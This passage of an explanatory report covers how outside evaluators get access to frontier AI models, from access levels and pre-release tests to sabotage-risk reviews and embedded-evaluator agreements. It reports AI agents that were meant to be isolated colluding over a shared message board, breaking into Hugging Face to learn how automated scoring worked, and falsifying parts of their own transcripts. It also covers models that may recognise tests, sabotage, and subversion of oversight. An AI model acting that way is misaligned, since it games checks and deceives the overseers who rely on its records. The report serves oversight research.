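The last kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers training data, code, documentation and the company's internal test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They could not have established this by prompting a finished model. Documents also show what a company knew when it made a decision, and testers can check the documents by interviewing staff.

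Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, which they map onto the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define that term in detail.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries with safeguards on or off, helpful-only version, raw reasoning, checkpoints | System prompt, topics in the training data, description and performance of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
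| AL2 | Also token probabilities, fine-tuning, responses of the safety filters | Also tool configurations and internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Also details of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Even the lowest level gives much more access than a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for the leading companies today. They knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and of no outsider who had tried AL3 methods on a closed model. Their survey relies on public information, so they could have missed a confidential arrangement.

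The three columns depend on one another. A tester who has only a week has little use for thousands of pages of documents. Access to token probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because the tester needs fewer samples. But documentation cannot replace access to the model if the suspected flaw is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training.

### The case for deeper access and the developers' reply

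An audit is "black-box" when the auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. As of early 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box. Casper and colleagues argue that such audits are too weak for the purpose. There are too many possible inputs to search, so auditors have to guess which prompts are relevant, and they miss jailbreaks and backdoors that standard tests don't cover. Auditors also cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of its filters. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. When auditors do find a flaw, the developer learns little from the result about how to fix it.

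Attackers can build an attack on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one, as Zou and colleagues did. An auditor limited to hand-written prompts may therefore have weaker tools than attackers do. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by persuading the public or a regulator to trust a system that has hardly been examined.

Some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with attacks that use the weights. Gradients are harder to use on text than on images, because text consists of separate tokens and cannot be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can. Methods for interpreting activations remain imperfect, and nobody has yet thoroughly explained how a large model works. The benefit of deeper access is therefore better established for attacks and fine-tuning than for interpretation.

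*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing because repeated queries are easy to run, work on any kind of model, show how the system would behave in practice, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. The two positions are compatible. Queries may be enough to support a claim about what users will experience, and the dispute is about claims that a system is safe against determined attackers.

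Developers object that deeper access exposes them to theft and leaks and costs too much. Most of what is known about these objections comes from their critics. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

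Giving outside testers access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from its token probabilities, and that gradients and activations make it easier to reconstruct the model. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Notes on how a tester got past a filter would be useful to others if they leaked. Someone who evaluates several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Evaluators can be attacked too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, for public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

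Both groups of researchers reply that companies can grant most of this access while keeping the weights on their own servers. A tester can develop a method on a mock model and submit it for the company to run on the real one, or work on site. Temporary accounts, logs and non-disclosure agreements limit what a tester can take away. Financial auditors and nuclear plant inspectors work under such rules, but they have the backing of governments or professional bodies. Casper and colleagues concede that, without similar legal structures, companies may find it harder to enforce the rules on visiting auditors than on their own staff. More technical solutions, such as hardware that lets two parties compute on data neither can see, are still slow and cumbersome for large models.

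The objection about theft applies most to giving testers a copy of the weights. It applies much less to an API with the safeguards off, because the company can vet the testers and record every request. A better argument against long tests is that staff have to supervise the testers, the release may be delayed, and the model may change during four weeks of testing, so that the tested version is no longer the released one. Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also resist thorough audits because they could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

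### Testing before release

Limited access can weaken a test's result, as it did in one of the earliest outside tests of a leading model before release. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, examined several early versions for abilities that might let the model gain power or resources. METR could not fine-tune these versions and never had access to the final one, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged both gaps in its system card, the report a company publishes with a new model, and wrote that a reliable judgment would require testers to fine-tune the model and test the final version.

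Some readers nevertheless mistook this work, and a similar exercise with Anthropic's Claude, for audits. METR objected in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It said that, apart from the lack of access, non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It added that there was no formal expectation that its findings would influence the decision to release. METR called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. A company can cite an "audit" in public, so a tester without an auditor's powers has good reason to reject the word.

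METR now publishes summaries of its evaluations before release, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Companies have also begun to share more. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that the findings did not contradict its own internal results.

Outside testers still get little time with models. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with the model. Apollo found low rates of deception but was concerned that the model might have recognized that it was being tested. More time with the company's own test transcripts might have helped to settle whether this explained the low rates. Without that, the result supported only the claim that the model rarely deceived in those scenarios.

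SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, had a similar experience with OpenAI's Astra in 2026. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days for testing. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then received four, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluations. AEF-1 states that independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organization, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

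With so little time, testers mostly run the tests they already have. They may catch an obvious danger, but they rarely have time to design a new test or rerun one that failed for technical reasons. More time would not remove another limit. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results generalize much beyond the settings tested.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

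An outsider can also examine a company's argument that its model is safe. In 2025, Anthropic wrote such an argument about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting safety research, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

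METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took just under ten weeks, from August 20 to October 28. A small team received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind one of the company's earlier safety decisions. They could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo about its tests of an early version of the model.

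METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's judgment. Anthropic had to say, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, and whether METR had enough access to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. It also planned to interview employees who had not yet seen them, to catch misstatements. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one employee, and it found no substantial inconsistency between that person's account and the checklist.

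The checklist led Anthropic to correct its report. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because the report relied partly on that reasoning as evidence of the model's intentions, and the reasoning is less trustworthy if training rewarded or punished what the model wrote there. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Prompting the model from outside would not have uncovered this, but an informed question to a company willing to investigate was enough.

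METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning, especially Anthropic's confidence that its tests had not missed hidden misbehavior. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model. It also could not publish the answers to the checklist, so readers have to rely on METR's account of them.

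Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR judged these redactions by four criteria:

- Scope: how much the company removed, and of what kind.
- Justification: whether METR accepted the reasons the company gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
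- Materiality: whether any removed passage bore on METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small and marked in the public text, and they covered matters such as training methods and data filtering. METR found them reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarize some of the evidence about how the models differed, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. For readers, the most useful criterion is probably whether a redaction is material, because that determines whether they can rely on the public version to follow the dispute.

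METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same criteria to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, but more quickly. METR received the draft on February 11, 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent its own draft on February 25. Anthropic revised the report by March 3, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but one of those contained only commercially sensitive information. The fifth was made for "public safety reasons", and METR would have listed operational security as a reason too. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

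METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had less confidence in the supporting arguments. It doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's intentions were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognized artificial scenarios. It also objected to the evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 had at first called this likely or already possible. They changed their answers after the company followed up, and METR could not tell whether they had felt pressure to do so. METR wrote that it would have been less sure of its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

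A review like this can show that an argument has a gap, as the survey example does. When it finds no gap, the conclusion depends on whether the company's materials are true and complete. METR marked several issues as resolved by private correspondence, which may have been justified, but readers cannot check it. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included that information in the report. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, and METR said it wanted future reviews to allow only redactions.

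Access can also extend across companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the breadth of analysis and depth of access made it possible to state the limits of the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. This is METR's assessment of its own work, written for its supporters, but it fits the pattern of the earlier reviews, in which missing information caused many of the caveats. The progress report also argues for reviewing a company periodically, not only when it releases a model, because the risks in question arise while staff are already using the model inside the company.

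### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders investigating such an event have to explain a known harm. In a July 28 post, METR set out what a thorough investigation should answer, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first concerns the event: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second concerns causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would address that.

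These questions require different kinds of access. Transcripts can show what the agents did. Finding out what they would have done in other circumstances requires running the same models again, and tracing the behavior to its origin requires training records. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

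The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was of the narrower kind. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days the three spent on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was a contractor for METR. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

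OpenAI had planned one two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a broader set for a third visit in mid-August. The investigators ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The extra visits also let them correct mistakes. For example, they had thought a term in the messages meant a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was one agent's name.

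They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. The attack seemed aimed more at learning how the automated scoring worked than at stealing the answers. Reaching that conclusion required access to the agents' raw reasoning, because their actions alone were consistent with either motive.

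The report discloses several limits on the investigation. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the investigation answered seven agreed questions. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned remedies, so much of METR's second group of questions remains unanswered. The data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and about 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained small passages that the agents had falsified. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

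The investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important without their agreement on how to describe it. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They considered OpenAI very forthcoming and thought it had set a strong precedent.

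Some readers were less satisfied. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong forum's version of the report, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. The repeated visits support both views, because OpenAI supplied more data each time the investigators found a gap, but if it had refused, they could only have reported the gap.

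## Agreeing terms for testers who work inside a company

Before the investigation of the Hugging Face incident could begin, OpenAI and the three investigators had to agree on which questions it would answer and what the company could redact. Every embedded evaluator needs such an agreement, and its terms largely determine what the public learns. Companies and testers used to negotiate these agreements privately, one at a time. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a total of seven arrangements with testers, and enough of the terms are public to compare them.

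### From written approval to "employee-like access"

The older terms let the developer decide what testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from the contracts that outside testers signed before a model's release. Testers could publish their results for research purposes, but only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text in writing. Results were confidential if the model was still unreleased on the planned publication date. The contract terms were also confidential, which made it hard for testers to tell readers what conditions they had worked under. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several testers, including METR and Apollo Research, published reports under this system.

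Terms could also vary within one company over a few weeks. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who were at OpenAI for part of the same period, had kept the right to say whether the company had removed anything important.

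On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to embed independent evaluators in AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and find risks its staff had overlooked.

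The details were harder to negotiate. Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. Such terms are hard to agree because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and evidence of risk. For example, a description of how a company rewards its model during training would interest a competitor, but an evaluator needs it to judge whether the training encouraged deception.

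### The programs of October and November 2026

Anthropic announced its program on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

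METR is in the third tier and has six employees at Anthropic. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after that review. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards through Faculty, its AI business. This partnership is at an early stage, with more limited terms than METR's. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

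OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research has sent the largest team whose size is public, six people for four months. They will investigate whether models secretly try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this subversion and divides the inquiry into four questions: whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs while OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question affects the others because, if a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, finding none in internal transcripts would prove much less.

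METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will have samples of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal computations, will monitor training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behavior.

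The table compares the publicly known terms.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluators | Anthropic chooses the organizations | OpenAI chooses the organizations and approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Scope and length | METR: risk assessments; SecureBio: one chapter of a report; Accenture: models and safeguards | Apollo: subversion, four months; METR: one training run; Transluce: alignment tests, six weeks; Goodfire: training runs |
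| Access | METR: roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with listed exceptions; SecureBio and Accenture: less | Apollo, METR and Transluce: selected models and records for the agreed task; Goodfire: "deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | METR takes none; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
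| Control over publication | METR: no veto, but redactions in narrow categories; SecureBio: approval needed | Redaction of confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Disclosing redactions | METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affected the conclusions |
| Disputes | METR can object in public | Transluce: contact person, then executives and a board committee, which it can also approach directly |
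| Conflicts of interest | METR's embedded team works apart from its other researchers | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |

### Choosing the people

Both companies choose who evaluates them, which experts cited by Reuters consider a threat to the evaluators' independence. OpenAI also reviews the individual staff members that Transluce wants to send. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives three grounds on which the company can screen them: security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) counts this approval among its reasons for doubting the program. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

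Some screening of individual testers is hard to avoid when outsiders will handle unreleased models. A company could misuse it to keep out a known critic, but the company's choice of which organization to invite probably matters more, because it can decline to invite an evaluator it fears. If a company does reject individuals, the evaluator could discourage abuse by publishing how many people the company rejected and on which of the agreed grounds.

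The size of the team also limits what it can examine. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

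The Hugging Face investigation somewhat supports Krell's objection. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the AI agents they used for much of the reading often produced overconfident or barely understandable output. More access therefore helps only while evaluators can still check what they receive. A small team can avoid this problem by choosing a few important claims and testing them thoroughly, as Apollo plans to do, but it can then report little about the rest of the company.

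### What evaluators may see

By default, METR's staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears that evaluators, who may also work for other companies, could carry the design to a competitor. The company says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them.

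METR also has to restrict access to the information among its own staff. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. This reduces the risk of leaks, but the embedded staff cannot ask most of their colleagues for help with a difficult finding. The restriction is significant because METR now has separate teams assessing Anthropic and OpenAI, and a comparison of the two companies is one of the more useful things it could offer the public.

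OpenAI's assessors start with an agreed set of materials. For Apollo, these include selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data and records of behavior that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Transluce will have the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It may request more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

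The difference is larger than a comparison of the two lists suggests, because an evaluator cannot request a document it does not know exists. An evaluator with general access to internal systems can come across a relevant record by accident, but one limited to agreed materials has to infer from them that something is missing.

METR will set its own priorities within the selected training run and decide which searches and experiments to repeat or change. In October, however, it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended. Ideally, it wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than this proposal. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is meant to be broader than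 the summer exercise, but the two organizations have yet to agree on its scope.

### What employees may tell them

Staff often know things that an outside tester might never find in a database, such as which test failed or which warning a manager ignored. The day before Anthropic announced its program, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

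OpenAI put more conditions on these conversations. Apollo's team can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If someone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

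A second rule bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and report it on that basis. If the logs are unavailable, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's commentary on the program, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

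Such a rule is useful because employees can be mistaken, especially about another team's work, and because a formal statement commits the company in a way that an engineer's remark doesn't. It could even strengthen a report, since OpenAI would find it hard to dispute a fact it had attested to. But the rule works worst for information that embarrasses the company, because the company has the least reason to confirm it. Readers learn little from a notice that OpenAI declined to attest to something if Apollo cannot say what it was. Asking for confirmation may also reveal which employee talked, particularly when only a few people knew the fact. Private interviews, as METR proposed, would reduce that risk only if evaluators could check the information without identifying the employee to management.

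### Redactions and disputes

Anthropic cannot veto what METR writes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, although it could in the sabotage reviews. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, as long as it does not reveal the removed text.

OpenAI's agreements cover wider categories of information. The company may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an evaluator sees on the premises. It may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove material simply because a finding is unfavorable. That limit is useful but hard to enforce because unfavorable findings will usually rest on confidential evidence.

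Both organizations can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, a freedom to explain working conditions that Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". This improves on the summer's monitoring exercise, after which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own. It also gives OpenAI a reason to redact less, because readers will learn if key evidence is missing, and that may do more damage than the evidence would have. Readers still won't be able to assess a conclusion for themselves if the key evidence for it has been removed.

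Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. If it found that OpenAI's tests overlook deception in such a model, the public report would have to leave out the result and rely on released models, and no explanation could make up for the omission. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee the company would still be warned.

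OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping unreleased models secret. But METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, because staff may already be using them and attackers may steal them. A ban on publishing findings until release prevents testers from reporting publicly during this period, and it could last indefinitely if a model is never released. OpenAI does not seem to apply the same ban to all its assessors, since one of Apollo's two planned public reports will cover the internal use of models.

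When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, they first try to settle the matter through OpenAI's contact person. Transluce can then take it to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly. The committee is independent of management but belongs to the foundation's board, so the procedure does not include a neutral outsider. Transluce can also put pressure on OpenAI through its right to report what the company refused. Similarly, METR can publicly object to a redaction at Anthropic but cannot reverse it.

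### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews are important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

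thezvi adds that none of the four assignments covers what the commentary regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who studies one training run may learn a great deal about the model without finding out whether managers ignored a warning before releasing it. thezvi nevertheless welcomes the program, calls the partners credible and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted there, finds METR's assignment extremely narrow but regards the collaborations as reasonable if they are a first step.

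OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said it was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI says it developed the rules with input from the assessors to balance access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presents the program as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026.

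These reasons explain why a company might begin cautiously, but the present terms are still unlike those of an employee. Anthropic also had no standards to follow, and it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. That comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because it has granted such access to only one organization so far, and SecureBio still needs its permission to publish. OpenAI's next steps will be a better test of its intentions. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the alignment tests and information on how their results influence decisions to release a model.

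### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. According to thezvi, who leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, the three were ostensibly dismissed for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration.

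The three employees said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were needed after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. When OpenAI announced its program in November, Korbak called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

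Both accounts can be true, because one concerns what the employees did and the other what they believe the company is doing. Without seeing the information the employees shared, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI had to dismiss them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune opinion piece from people who help AI whistleblowers, presents the case as evidence of the dangers of self-regulation. That conclusion is well founded if OpenAI punished the three for cooperating with investigators, but too strong if they broke a clear and reasonable rule.

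Either way, the dismissals could make employees reluctant to talk to assessors, a concern thezvi also raises. A cautious employee will now want to know exactly what is permitted before answering a question. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may share with an embedded assessor and promising not to punish them for sharing it. Anthropic took a step in this direction by encouraging staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, but that is weaker than a guarantee against retaliation.

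### Common standards for evaluation agreements

The seven arrangements have different terms, so readers need a way to compare the resulting reports. AEF-1, the standard under which SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with Astra, offers one. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organizations that test AI systems, and sets conditions for access, independence and transparency. An evaluator compares the conditions it received with the standard and discloses the differences. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

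The standard makes poor testing conditions visible in a form that readers will recognize from one report to the next, but it does not oblige a developer to offer anything. It should also help evaluators negotiate, because a tester who asks for more time can point to a published minimum instead of its own preference. However, a company can accept the embarrassment, as OpenAI did in SecureBio's case, and meeting a minimum does not show that an evaluation was thorough enough for the claim it is supposed to support.

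*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. The auditor also evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. A model can pass every test while the company stores its weights carelessly or ignores its own release rules, so the paper recommends that auditors examine the organization as well as its products.

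AVERI proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1, the lowest, covers time-limited audits of particular systems. AAL-4 requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The higher levels depend partly on technical methods that still need research.

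OpenAI's short pilots with agreed materials resemble the lower end of this scale. METR's team at Anthropic comes closer to the continuous presence that the upper levels require, but it still depends on the company's cooperation. Such labels could stop a company from presenting a six-week review as a full audit. They could also create false confidence if an auditor meets a level's formal requirements without examining the questions that matter, a familiar problem with certificates in other industries.

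### Payment and conflicts of interest

METR does not accept payment from AI companies. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organizations and public institutions such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, which gives it the means to refuse a bad agreement. Transluce also accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI supplies devices, workspace and computing.

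Other evaluators accept payment from the developer. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said it offered all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and that payment never depended on the results. This condition prevents a developer from paying for favorable findings, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again may still hold back harsh criticism. An unpaid evaluator may also want to be invited back, because without access it has nothing to report. The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged a related concern.

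Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, although under Anthropic's own criteria evaluators should not depend on the company financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also helps companies and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Critics cited by Tom's Hardware compare this to conflicts of interest in accounting and think that only government regulation would solve the problem.

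Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that is about $400 million a year on average, more than five times what METR raised in its six months. The comparison is rough, because METR's money also pays for research unrelated to embedded evaluation, but it suggests that company-funded evaluation could soon be much larger than philanthropically funded evaluation. If so, the rules on payment will affect most of the field, and a nonprofit's refusal of fees will protect only a small part of it.

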